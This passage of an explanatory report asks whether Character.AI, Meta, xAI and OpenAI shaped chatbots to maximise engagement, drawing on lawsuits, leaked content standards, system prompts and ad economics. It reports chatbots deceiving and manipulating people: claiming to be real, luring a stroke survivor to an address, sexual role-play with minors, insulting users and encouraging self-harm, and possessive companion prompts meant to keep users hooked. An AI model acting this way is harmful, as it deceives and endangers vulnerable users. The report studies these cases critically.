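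If the chats read as Doe described, the app worked against a parent's attempt to reduce its use. A model trained to maximize time spent would be expected to do this, but a model that simply agrees with its user would also side with an angry teenager against his parents. Doe understandably blamed "the people programming it", but her testimony about the harm isn't evidence of what they intended.

Three more families sued in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. In one of the Colorado cases, Juliana Peralta's parents say she died by suicide at 13 after forming a bond with a character called Hero. Kentucky's complaint cites a *60 Minutes* report that she mentioned her intention to the chatbots 55 times and that the app never alerted her parents. Character.AI told the programme that it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

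In the same report, psychologist Mitch Prinstein said that chatbots' sycophantic design and use of children's data keep children engaged for as long as possible. He was describing such products from the outside, so although he may be right, his statement doesn't show how Character.AI's managers chose a model.

### Kentucky's case

On 8 January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had urged more than a dozen technology companies to strengthen safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers. Kentucky's outside law firm had helped lead lawsuits over opioids and social media addiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

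Kentucky alleges that Character.AI designed its characters "to entice children in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The state says the company keeps people on the app by creating new characters to match demand and market trends. Adding characters would be a way to raise usage through product features, without requiring any change to the model.

The state has better support for its claim that Character.AI measures usage closely. It says the company tracks usage by platform and by age group, including for children under 13. JD Supra's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI* says parents can receive a weekly email from the company with their child's average daily time on the app and the characters the child talks to most. Character.AI could therefore have identified the children who used it for hours a day, though this doesn't show whether anyone at the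 company acted on that information.

Kentucky blacked out many details in the January version of the complaint. On 7 October 2026 it filed an unredacted version and shared it with Reuters, whose report NDTV carried as *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly"*. The new details include chats from 2025 in which characters insulted users or encouraged them to harm themselves. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help centre to complain that a chatbot had become aggressive and mocked them for having a mental illness.

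The email is good evidence that at least one complaint of this kind reached the company. The chats are harder to assess because Reuters could not establish how they came about. They are better evidence of weak safety filters than of a push for engagement, since a chatbot that insults people seems likely to drive many of them away. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but it has said that it prioritizes users' safety.

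### Did usage data train the model?

None of the published excerpts from these filings shows that Character.AI used return rate or time spent to train models or choose between them. The closest evidence is more general.

Garcia's complaint says the company described a "closed-loop strategy", in which it trained its own model, used it to run the chatbots and then fed "usage data" back into training. The complaint's source is an Axios article from August 2024, not a company document. "Usage data" could mean the text of conversations, users' ratings, or measurements such as session length, and only the last would be an engagement metric.

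Elsewhere the lawyers accuse the company of training its system on data from Sewell and other children. The claim is mainly that the company took children's private conversations without valid consent. A company can train a model to imitate such conversations without rewarding it for keeping anyone online.

Training on conversation text could still favour heavy users. Suppose 1,000 people send three messages a day and ten people send 300 each. Both groups send 3,000 messages, so about 1% of users supply half the messages. Unless the company limits how much text it takes from each person, the model will learn disproportionately from the people who use it most. No public evidence shows whether Character.AI set such a limit.

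The states made a similar claim in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026), forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company collects chats, ages, health disclosures and "usage patterns and behaviors", and uses the data for analytics, personalization, age checks and making money, as well as "to train and improve their product". This description doesn't link each kind of data to a purpose, so the company may, for example, have trained its model on chats and used usage patterns only to estimate people's ages.

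Kentucky's wording is narrower. Its complaint says the company used session metrics for "product analytics, personalization, and monetization", which doesn't mention training. The complaint also says that Character.AI controls its own "reinforcement-learning protocols", but not what the training rewarded. Kentucky's lawyers mention the protocols to argue that the company is responsible for what its chatbots write.

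According to Garcia's complaint, Character.AI stopped training models from scratch after the Google deal in August 2024 and began adapting freely available ones, such as Meta's Llama. If the closed loop existed, it could have shaped the model that Sewell used, but it is much weaker evidence about the chatbots in Kentucky's examples from 2025.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 from 24 November. Minors could still use other features, including Stories, which lets them set up scenarios between characters. The company said it was introducing technology to check users' ages.

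The states consider these measures inadequate. Kentucky says a child can still get in with a false birth date. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the attorneys general object that the restriction covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors. They also object that it is voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it.

The change probably reduced Character.AI's usage. The attorneys general, citing Kentucky's complaint, say company records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, including more than 2.1 million belonging to people who gave an age under 18. That is about one account in ten, and the attorneys general believe the company had misclassified many other minors as adults. These figures count every account ever created, so they don't show how many minors were still active.

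The company was willing to lose some of these users, which is evidence that it didn't put engagement above everything else by late 2025. But it faced several lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry by then, so this is weak evidence about its earlier priorities.

Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* gives a lower figure for active users in October 2026 than the 20 million in Kentucky's complaint. The attorneys general were still citing more than 20 million monthly users that month, so the two figures may measure different things, and the ban may not explain the gap.

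### What the settlements left undecided

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's suit. It was one of several families' lawsuits that the companies agreed to settle early that year, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Neither CBS News nor Reuters reported the terms.

As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it had contributed to Sewell's death. Google never had to present evidence to answer the claim about what it knew. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling on speech. As FIRE explains, defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Other judges can cite her opinion but don't have to follow it.

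The settlement also ended the best chance of learning how Character.AI had chosen the model that Sewell used. At a trial, Garcia's lawyers could have questioned the founders under oath about what the closed loop contained and which measurements they used to compare models. If the company had never rewarded engagement, its lawyers could have used the same testimony to show that. The settlement isn't evidence for either account, since it may have spared both sides a painful and expensive trial.

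### The states and the bankruptcy

Kentucky was not part of the families' settlements and continued its case. It was still the only state whose attorney general had sued Character.AI when the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News reports that Pennsylvania also sued, in May. According to Bot Mutiny, the state's medical board brought that action over a character that claimed to be a licensed doctor, so it has little bearing on engagement.

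Other states had investigated Character.AI after Garcia's suit and identified possible violations of consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They tried to negotiate terms with the company but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy.

The company blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint. It hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve the private suits and government investigations together, and to sell the business by late November or early December. If no buyer wanted to keep the platform running, the company would close it. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's technology, though other bidders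 could offer more.

On 14 October the 40 attorneys general filed a notice listing their demands for any buyer, including stronger age checks, limits on open-ended chat for minors and a chance for users to delete their data before a sale. They also want to stop a buyer from training models on chats in ways that users and parents haven't validly agreed to. The training restriction would protect privacy, but a new owner could still choose models by users' return rate, since that doesn't require training on chats.

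By December 2026, no court was reported to have ruled on whether Kentucky's allegations were true. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits, but states can usually continue suits that enforce consumer protection law. Kentucky's case is therefore the most likely of these lawsuits to produce records of how Character.AI tested its models, if the state asks for them and the company or its buyer has kept them.

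## Meta and xAI: reports that executives pushed for more engaging chatbots

Through its lawsuit against Meta, New Mexico has already obtained internal messages about how the company designed its chatbots. Kentucky may still get similar messages from Character.AI. The Meta messages and several press reports describe Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pressing staff to put fewer restrictions on chatbots. People interviewed about xAI describe similar pressure from its founder, Elon Musk, and two of them name a usage metric that he promoted. There is much less evidence that either company used such a metric to train a model or choose between models.

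### The Wall Street Journal on Meta's companions

Meta offers a general assistant, Meta AI, inside Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and lets people create their own characters with AI Studio. In April 2025, after hundreds of test conversations, The Wall Street Journal reported in *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* that both kinds of chatbot would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. People who had worked on the chatbots told the paper that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser restrictions. The Journal wrote that Meta wanted the chatbots to be "as engaging as possible".

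Meta first loosened its chatbot rules after a 2023 hacker conference where contestants tried to make different companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals', but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, despite staff warnings that minors would be able to reach chatbots willing to take part in sexual fantasies.

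According to employees, Zuckerberg complained in autumn 2024 that managers were too slow to make the chatbots humanlike. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said. He asked why the chatbots couldn't draw on a user's profile, send the first message or join a video call, and why they needed such strict limits on conversation.

These accounts are fairly good evidence that Zuckerberg wanted livelier chatbots and wanted people to use them. They are weak evidence about engagement metrics, because none of the remarks mentions minutes, daily users or return rates. An overly cautious chatbot is also a worse product, and an executive can notice that without usage data. His comparison with Snapchat and TikTok suggests he was worried about losing a market to competitors.

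Meta's assistant had nearly a billion monthly users, according to a Journal figure cited in a 27 May letter to Meta that the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published. Yet the Journal also reported in April that chatbots were "not yet hugely popular" among Meta's three billion users. Both could be true, since Meta AI sits in the apps' search bar and a monthly count includes people who try it once. If many people use it only briefly, Meta has a reason to want them to stay longer, though that is an inference about its motive.

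Meta's product team, by contrast, tried to encourage people to use the characters to plan holidays, discuss sport and get help with homework, but people still used them mainly for companionship, often romantic.

Meta called the Journal's tests manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use its chatbots. A spokesman said the scenario was so manufactured that it was "hypothetical", and denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. The company nevertheless stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play. It also limited explicit conversations in the voices of celebrities. Meta had paid some of those celebrities as much as seven figures to make the chatbots more popular.

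### Chatbots that write first

By July 2025 Meta was testing one of the features Zuckerberg had asked about. Business Insider had seen documents from Alignerr, a data-labelling company working for Meta, about a project known there as "Omni". Characters made in AI Studio would message Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram users unprompted, following up on earlier conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025).

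Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes Alignerr's guidelines, in which the stated purpose is to "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". This retention goal was in writing, whereas most claims about engagement at Meta rest on what people remember hearing.

The guidelines also limited when a chatbot could send follow-up messages. The Decoder reported that the user must have sent at least five messages within a 14-day period, and that the chatbot could send only one follow-up if the user didn't answer. Heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* instead describes the 14 days as the period after a conversation starts when the chatbot may follow up.

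These limits keep the chatbots from sending a stream of messages to people who have lost interest. They also focus the feature on people who have shown interest and so are more likely to reply. None of these reports mentions a cap on follow-ups to people who keep replying.

A feature like this can raise a return rate without improving the chatbot. Suppose Meta judged its characters by the retention measure that Han and colleagues used for Meta AI, activity between days 8 and 14. A user sends a character five messages about a film on day 1 and then forgets about the character. On day 10 the character sends a message asking whether they have seen the sequel, and they reply "not yet". They now count as retained, just like a user who came back because they missed the character.

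The guidelines were for contractors whose work helps train the chatbots, so they connect the retention goal to training more closely than anything in the Journal's report does. Contractors can judge whether a follow-up message is friendly and relevant, but they can't see whether it brings users back, so the goal in their instructions is not itself a reward signal. No report describes Meta training these characters on data about whether users returned.

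Heise quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the messages would let people continue to explore topics of interest and have more meaningful conversations. Meta would not comment on whether the characters might carry advertising. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that the company later connected people's AI chats to its advertising business.

### The content standards

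On 14 August 2025 Reuters published two reports by Jeff Horwitz, who had also written the Journal's April report. Both Reuters reports appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Horwitz had seen a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

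Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta did not require chatbots to give accurate information. It also did not restrict them from claiming to be real or suggesting that people meet them.

Standards like these can change a model's behaviour without mentioning usage. Suppose a chatbot drafts ten answers to a lonely user, and three of them are flirtatious. If a strict rule has reviewers reject those three, training makes flirting rarer. A looser rule that lets reviewers accept all ten doesn't itself encourage flirting. But if the company also pushes the model towards engagement by rewarding answers that users like, and users like being flirted with, training will make flirting more common.

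Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement, though none of the passages he quotes gives engagement as a reason for them. Two of the employees described meetings in 2024 at which Zuckerberg scolded managers for releasing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on what Zuckerberg told the managers.

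This is weaker confirmation of the April report than it sounds. Horwitz wrote both reports, so he may have spoken to some of the same people, and the 2024 meetings may be the ones the Journal had already described.

One of the August reports concerned Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had been mentally impaired since a stroke. "Big sis Billie", a character Meta itself had created, told him it was real, professed romantic feelings and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025, he fell on his way to catch a train there and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

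The entire exchange was about a thousand words long, so Meta would not have spotted Wongbandue by looking for unusually heavy use, whether it measured minutes or messages.

Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that the best way to sustain usage is to "prey on our deepest desires to be seen". She was describing an incentive she knows well from working in the industry, but she had left Meta by late 2023 and so did not witness the 2024 decisions.

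Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on flirting with children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. It is odd that so many senior staff approved a rule that contradicted company policy, though they may not have read every example in the 200-page document. Meta kept its rules allowing romantic role-play with adults.

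### The New Mexico documents

In January 2026 a New Mexico court filing made public some internal Meta messages that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had obtained through discovery. The messages date from early 2024, around the time Meta released its companion chatbots, so they don't depend on what employees remembered a year later.

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes objections from senior safety staff. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for".

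The messages suggest that Zuckerberg supported some restrictions and opposed others. In February 2024, one employee wrote that Zuckerberg thought companions should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, at least, and that adults should not have romances with characters under 18. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to allow adults "racier conversation". In March, another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision".

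Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The message about parental controls is an employee's account of what managers said he had decided. But the employee wrote it to a colleague at the time, not for a reporter or a court, which makes Meta's 2025 denial that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards harder to accept in full.

The documents are less helpful on why he wanted fewer restrictions. According to the meeting summary, he thought Meta should present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship". The summary doesn't give usage as his reason. Executives may choose principles that suit their commercial interests, and a control that lets parents switch off a chatbot will reduce its use. But in the messages Reuters quotes, nobody writes that a restriction would reduce the number of users or the time they spend.

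Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. The messages do record both instructions, but Meta did not fully carry out the second, since the Journal found a sexualized schoolgirl character on its platforms more than a year later.

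### Changes for teenagers

Meta tightened access for teenagers in several steps. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg initially vetoed a proposal to limit companions to older teenagers, but that late in 2024, after a long campaign by staff, he approved the first step, which barred registered teenage accounts from characters created by other users. Meta AI itself remained open to everyone aged 13 and over.

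After the Journal shared its findings, Meta gave teenage accounts a separate version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta added further rules for teenagers after the August reports. In January 2026, about a week before the New Mexico documents became public, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it could build a new version.

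At each step, Meta accepted that teenagers would use its chatbots less, so it did not put engagement above everything else. But most of the changes followed questions from reporters or came shortly before a trial, so they are better evidence of how Meta responds to outside pressure than of what it wanted when it designed the chatbots.

### The verdict and the judge's order

A New Mexico jury found on 24 March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. Jurors agreed that the company had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to The Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $375 million, Fortune (2026) reported, or $5,000 per violation.

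The verdict mainly concerned the safety of Facebook and Instagram. According to WSOC-TV's *Jury orders Meta to pay $375 million over child safety violations* (2026), Torrez filed the suit in 2023. Meta had not yet released the companions. Press accounts of the verdict describe no finding about why Meta designed its chatbots as it did.

In August, after hearing a second phase of the case without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. He ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reported that he also told Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots.

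His five-year order sets monthly limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram and restricts notifications. The reported chatbot rules cover the content of conversations rather than their length. Because Meta's chatbots are inside those apps, the monthly limits may also reduce the time teenagers spend with the chatbots.

Meta argued at trial that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to clean water, and that young people in the state also use other platforms. It said it would appeal the verdict and the order.

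### Musk's "user active seconds"

Musk promoted the time people spend on a product as a measure of success before he applied it to xAI's chatbot, Grok. In January 2024 he posted a graph of the total seconds people spent on X, his social network, which showed a seven-day average of 360.7 billion, according to Robison (2024). If that is a daily figure, it equals about 100 million hours.

In early 2026 The Washington Post published an investigation of xAI by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which The Nightly also carried. It draws on documents and on interviews with people including more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. The reporters write that Musk pushed to make Grok more popular after he left his government post in May 2025. Two people said he repeatedly championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking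 to Grok, in meetings.

The reporters cite no document for the metric, but Musk's posts about X make the claim easy to believe. If xAI adds up the seconds of all its users, as Musk did for X, the heaviest users will dominate the total. Someone who talks to a companion for three hours contributes 10,800 seconds, as much as 36 people who each spend five minutes getting an answer. A count of daily active users would give that person the same weight as each of the 36.

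Grok had far fewer users than ChatGPT, which had about 700 million a week according to The Decoder's *Musk's xAI reports 64 million monthly Grok users, far behind ChatGPT*, a summary of a 2025 New York Times report. The Decoder also reports that Musk tried to make Grok "edgier" in the hope of growth on X, and that Grok then produced antisemitic and racist answers. Sherwood News, summarizing the same Times report, writes that he wanted Grok to be less "woke" and more popular. He therefore had both political and commercial reasons for changing Grok, and neither summary mentions how long users spent with the chatbot.

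### Ani and the other companions

Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a sexualized companion with an anime-style avatar. In source code that the Post obtained from Grok's website and verified, xAI instructed the model to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be possessive and extremely jealous, and to swear when jealous.

For its other companions, xAI wrote instructions such as "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question or a random story". This instruction is meant to keep people talking, so it is better evidence of an engagement aim than Ani's jealousy, which could simply be part of a character that some people enjoy. Another instruction called for a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now".

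These instructions, like a system prompt, leave the model unchanged. In the lines the Post quotes, xAI tells Ani to seek affection but sets no score or reward for getting it.

The reporters also write that xAI at first told people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, but had dropped that rule for some of them by summer 2025. One employee who worked on Grok's audio said the team regularly trained it on sexually explicit conversations, and a manager described work to train Grok for such exchanges. The Post obtained a copy of a waiver that xAI had asked staff to sign, accepting that they would work with disturbing content.

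Some employees took the waiver as a sign that xAI would now produce anything that might attract and keep users. That was their interpretation, though they may well have been right, given what Musk was saying in meetings. The Post doesn't report that anyone used "user active seconds" to score answers or compare models.

The Post also linked the push for popularity to the wave of sexualized images of real people that Grok produced in January 2026. Knobloch, in *Media report*, goes further and suggests that the images may have been a deliberate way to make X more interesting. Grok's average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December. But a scandal can make people curious enough to install an app, and download counts don't measure how long they stayed or whether they returned.

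Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment. Musk said publicly that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. He is not reported to have responded to the account of the metric or the companions' instructions.

### Pressure, features and training

| Route | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Company target | Employees' accounts of Zuckerberg's complaints, with no reported metric | Two people's account of "user active seconds", with no reported target |
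| Features and prompts | Written guidelines for unprompted messages, with retention as an aim | Companions' instructions, in code that the Post verified |
| Candidate selection | A proposal by Han and colleagues to test models for predicted hearts | Nothing reported |
| Training | Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts; loose content standards | Employees' accounts of training on sexual material, with no reported link to the metric |

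For both companies, the strongest evidence is about features, because it comes from instructions that the companies or their contractors wrote. Both companies' leaders also wanted more popular chatbots. Zuckerberg's reported complaints led to specific changes in Meta's rules, although nobody has said which metric he wanted to raise. Musk reportedly named a metric, but nobody has described a particular model decision that followed from it.

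Han and colleagues' experiment involved Meta AI, the general assistant. No published account links the experiment to the companion characters or to Zuckerberg's complaint that the chatbots were boring.

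## How advertising and subscriptions shape the incentive

How a company makes money affects what it gains when people use its chatbot more. Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026). OpenAI relied largely on subscriptions and business customers until February 2026, when it began showing ads in ChatGPT. Critics fear that advertising will push OpenAI towards models that keep people talking. But companies that sell subscriptions also have reasons to retain users.

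### Subscriptions: the value of fewer cancellations

A subscriber pays the same amount each month until they cancel. If $m$ is the monthly price and $c$ is the share of subscribers who cancel each month, the expected revenue from a new subscriber is

$$V = m + m(1-c) + m(1-c)^2 + \dots = \frac{m}{c}$$

If a hypothetical chatbot costs $20 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. Cutting monthly cancellations to 4% raises the average stay to 25 months and revenue per subscriber to $500, even if subscribers send no more messages per month.

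Extra messages reduce profit on a flat-fee subscription because the company pays for the computing behind every answer. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and the company spends $3 a month serving a light user and $15 serving a heavy one. If 5% of each group cancels every month, the company makes an average of $340 from a light user and $100 from a heavy user before they cancel. The heavy user would be worth as much only if their monthly cancellation rate fell to about 1.5%.

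Usage limits can let a company earn more from heavy use instead of losing money on it. OpenAI caps how much subscribers can use its newest models, and in November 2026 it corrected a billing error that had let people use GPT-6.2 for longer than intended. Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, notes that the correction could lead heavy users to buy extra credits or a more expensive plan.

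A company that charges a flat subscription gains little when users spend more time with its chatbot, but a lot when they become attached to it and keep subscribing. Better answers reduce cancellations, but so does a companion that people can't bear to lose. In the example, flattery that cut monthly cancellations from 5% to 4% would be worth $100 per subscriber.

### Advertising: revenue that rises with use

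A company that sells ads earns money when people see or click on them. Its monthly revenue is

$$R = U \times s \times a \times p$$

where $U$ is the number of users, $s$ is the number of sessions per user, $a$ is the number of ads per session and $p$ is the average price per ad.

A chatbot company with a million users who each open the app 20 times a month would take in $200,000 a month if it showed one ad in every two sessions and earned two cents per ad. If people opened the app 22 times instead, revenue would rise to $220,000. Under a flat subscription, those two extra visits would bring in nothing unless they made people less likely to cancel. Longer sessions also raise advertising revenue if they leave room for more ads.

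Computing costs also limit this incentive. Each session in the example earns one cent, so an extra session makes money if it costs 0.6 cents to run and loses money if it costs 1.5 cents. A company that shows few ads therefore has little direct reason to prolong conversations. That reason grows as the company shows more ads, charges more for them or finds cheaper ways to run the model.

### From "last resort" to a test

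According to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, Altman called advertising a "last resort" for ChatGPT about two years before OpenAI adopted it. Costs help explain the change. DeepLearning.AI's article *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and used computing power that cost an estimated $9 billion or more.

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), that it would test ads in the United States in the free version and in Go, a plan that costs $8 a month, but not in the more expensive plans. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, defended the decision at Davos five days later. She said the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*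 (2026).

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, placing labelled ads below the answers. In its launch announcement (Romanian edition, *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT*, 2026), OpenAI said it chooses ads using the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their past interactions with ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. OpenAI does not show ads to people it believes are under 18, or next to conversations on subjects such as mental health and politics.

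People on ChatGPT's free plan can turn the ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day. The lower limit hardly affects light users but restricts heavy users considerably, so the people who keep the ads are probably those who use ChatGPT most.

### The pledge on time spent

In January OpenAI also published principles for its advertising. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would never sell people's data to advertisers and that it would always offer a way to avoid ads. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and said that it puts user trust and user experience above revenue.

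The pledge covers only part of what raises advertising revenue. It doesn't mention retention, so OpenAI could comply with its wording while trying to bring people back more often.

In August 2025, Turley said OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximize time spent. That is also out of date, because six months later the company had a second source of income that can grow with use.

When OpenAI restated its principles at the launch of the test, it left the sentence about time spent out of the passage on long-term value. It also referred readers to the January principles, so the omission doesn't mean it had dropped the pledge. According to the Advisor Perspectives column, OpenAI would find this pledge harder to keep than its promises on answers and personal data, which had a decent chance of being kept in the short term.

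In March, OpenAI reported that ads in ChatGPT had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that people rarely dismissed them. In August, it said its measures of trust and experience had remained strong. It gave no figures. The dismissal rate doesn't measure whether the model's answers have changed or whether people are using ChatGPT more than they would like.

### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the test began. She had spent two years guiding safety policies and shaping how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In a New York Times essay explaining her decision, she compared OpenAI's choices with Facebook's.

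Hitzig did not object to all advertising, but she was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She called these disclosures "an archive of human candor that has no precedent" and warned that advertising built on them could manipulate people, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports. She also doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* reports that she compared the company with Facebook, which had once promised users control over their data.

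Hitzig's warning about manipulation applies even if nobody spends more time with ChatGPT, because an advertiser could exploit a fear that someone mentioned once in a two-minute chat. Her distrust of OpenAI's promises bears more directly on engagement, since the pledge on time spent depends on the company's willingness to keep it. Hitzig had worked on pricing, so her view of the commercial pressure deserves weight, but it is still a prediction about what OpenAI will do, and she made it before the company had earned much from ads.

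Hitzig ends her essay with the two outcomes she fears most: a technology that manipulates the people who use it for free, and one that benefits only the few who can afford it. She therefore doesn't consider subscriptions alone a good answer either. One of her alternatives is a cooperative like MIDATA in Switzerland, whose members store their health data on an encrypted platform and decide case by case whether researchers may use it.

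Friar's argument about access addresses the fear that only paying customers will benefit, but not whether OpenAI will keep its promises once advertising brings in much more money. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes that regulators require independent audits of AI advertising systems and a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that align models. That separation would make it harder for engineers to use ad clicks as a reward signal, but managers could still release whichever candidate model brought people back most often.

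European law may bring some outside scrutiny. On 31 August 2026 the European Union placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of its Digital Services Act, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. OpenAI has four months to comply with the tier's rules, which include identifying and reducing risks to users' mental well-being.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising. Criticism of chatbot ads was a central theme of its first Super Bowl campaign, in February 2026. According to AIChief, Altman called the campaign "dishonest" and said that Anthropic was selling an expensive product to "rich people", while OpenAI was committed to free access.

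Anthropic's promise removes one reason to increase use, but the company also sells subscriptions, so it still benefits when fewer people cancel. Anthropic probably also gives up less revenue by keeping the promise than OpenAI would. It took an early lead in selling coding and productivity tools, and its revenue for the June quarter was $11.6 billion, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. A company with many business customers has less need to earn money from people who use its chatbot for free. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which may put more pressure on the promise.

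Meta can profit from chats without placing ads in them. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI to personalize the ads they see, the change Roytburg reported. In the advertising formula, this raises the price per ad on Facebook or Instagram rather than the number of ads in the chatbot. If someone sees 1,000 ads a month at one cent each, and a chat about renovating their kitchen lets Meta charge 2% more for those ads, the chat earns Meta an extra 20 cents that month, regardless of its length.

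This differs from an incentive based on time spent. A chatbot that gets people to talk about their plans, worries and tastes is more valuable to Meta than one that keeps them playing a word game for an hour. Friendly follow-up questions would serve that purpose, but they are also a normal part of conversation, so finding them wouldn't show why Meta trained a model to ask them.

Google, like Meta, runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses, so it could afford to offer its chatbot, Gemini, without ads and still have a commercial reason to make it popular. ChatGPT already handles about a fifth as many search queries as Google, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026). When someone asks ChatGPT which camera to buy instead of searching on Google, Google loses a chance to show them an ad. If they asked Gemini instead, they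 would at least still be using a Google product. This incentive is inferred from Google's business and is not evidence of how Google has trained Gemini.

### ChatGPT's advertising business in late 2026

Within six weeks of the ads' US launch, ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in $100 million a year on an annualized basis, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide*. The annualized figure had reached $1 billion by 31 August, when OpenAI published *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and it passed $2 billion in November.

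OpenAI calculated the higher figure of $3 billion by multiplying its revenue on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, up to a full year. Friar herself cautioned that it would take a while to become a steady rate. Digiday's *How shoppers are adopting AI for product research ahead of Black Friday* (2026) cites an outside estimate from AdClarity that is compatible with the slower growth before November. It put spending on ChatGPT ads at $116.6 million in October, or about $1.4 billion a year.

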